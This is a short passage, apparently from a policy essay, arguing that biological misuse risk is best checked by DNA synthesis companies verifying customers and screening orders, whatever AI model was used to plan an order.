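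In biology, the useful barriers are mostly outside computing. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can verify customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. These checks would work equally well whether a customer planned the order with a closed model, a modified copy of K3 or no AI.
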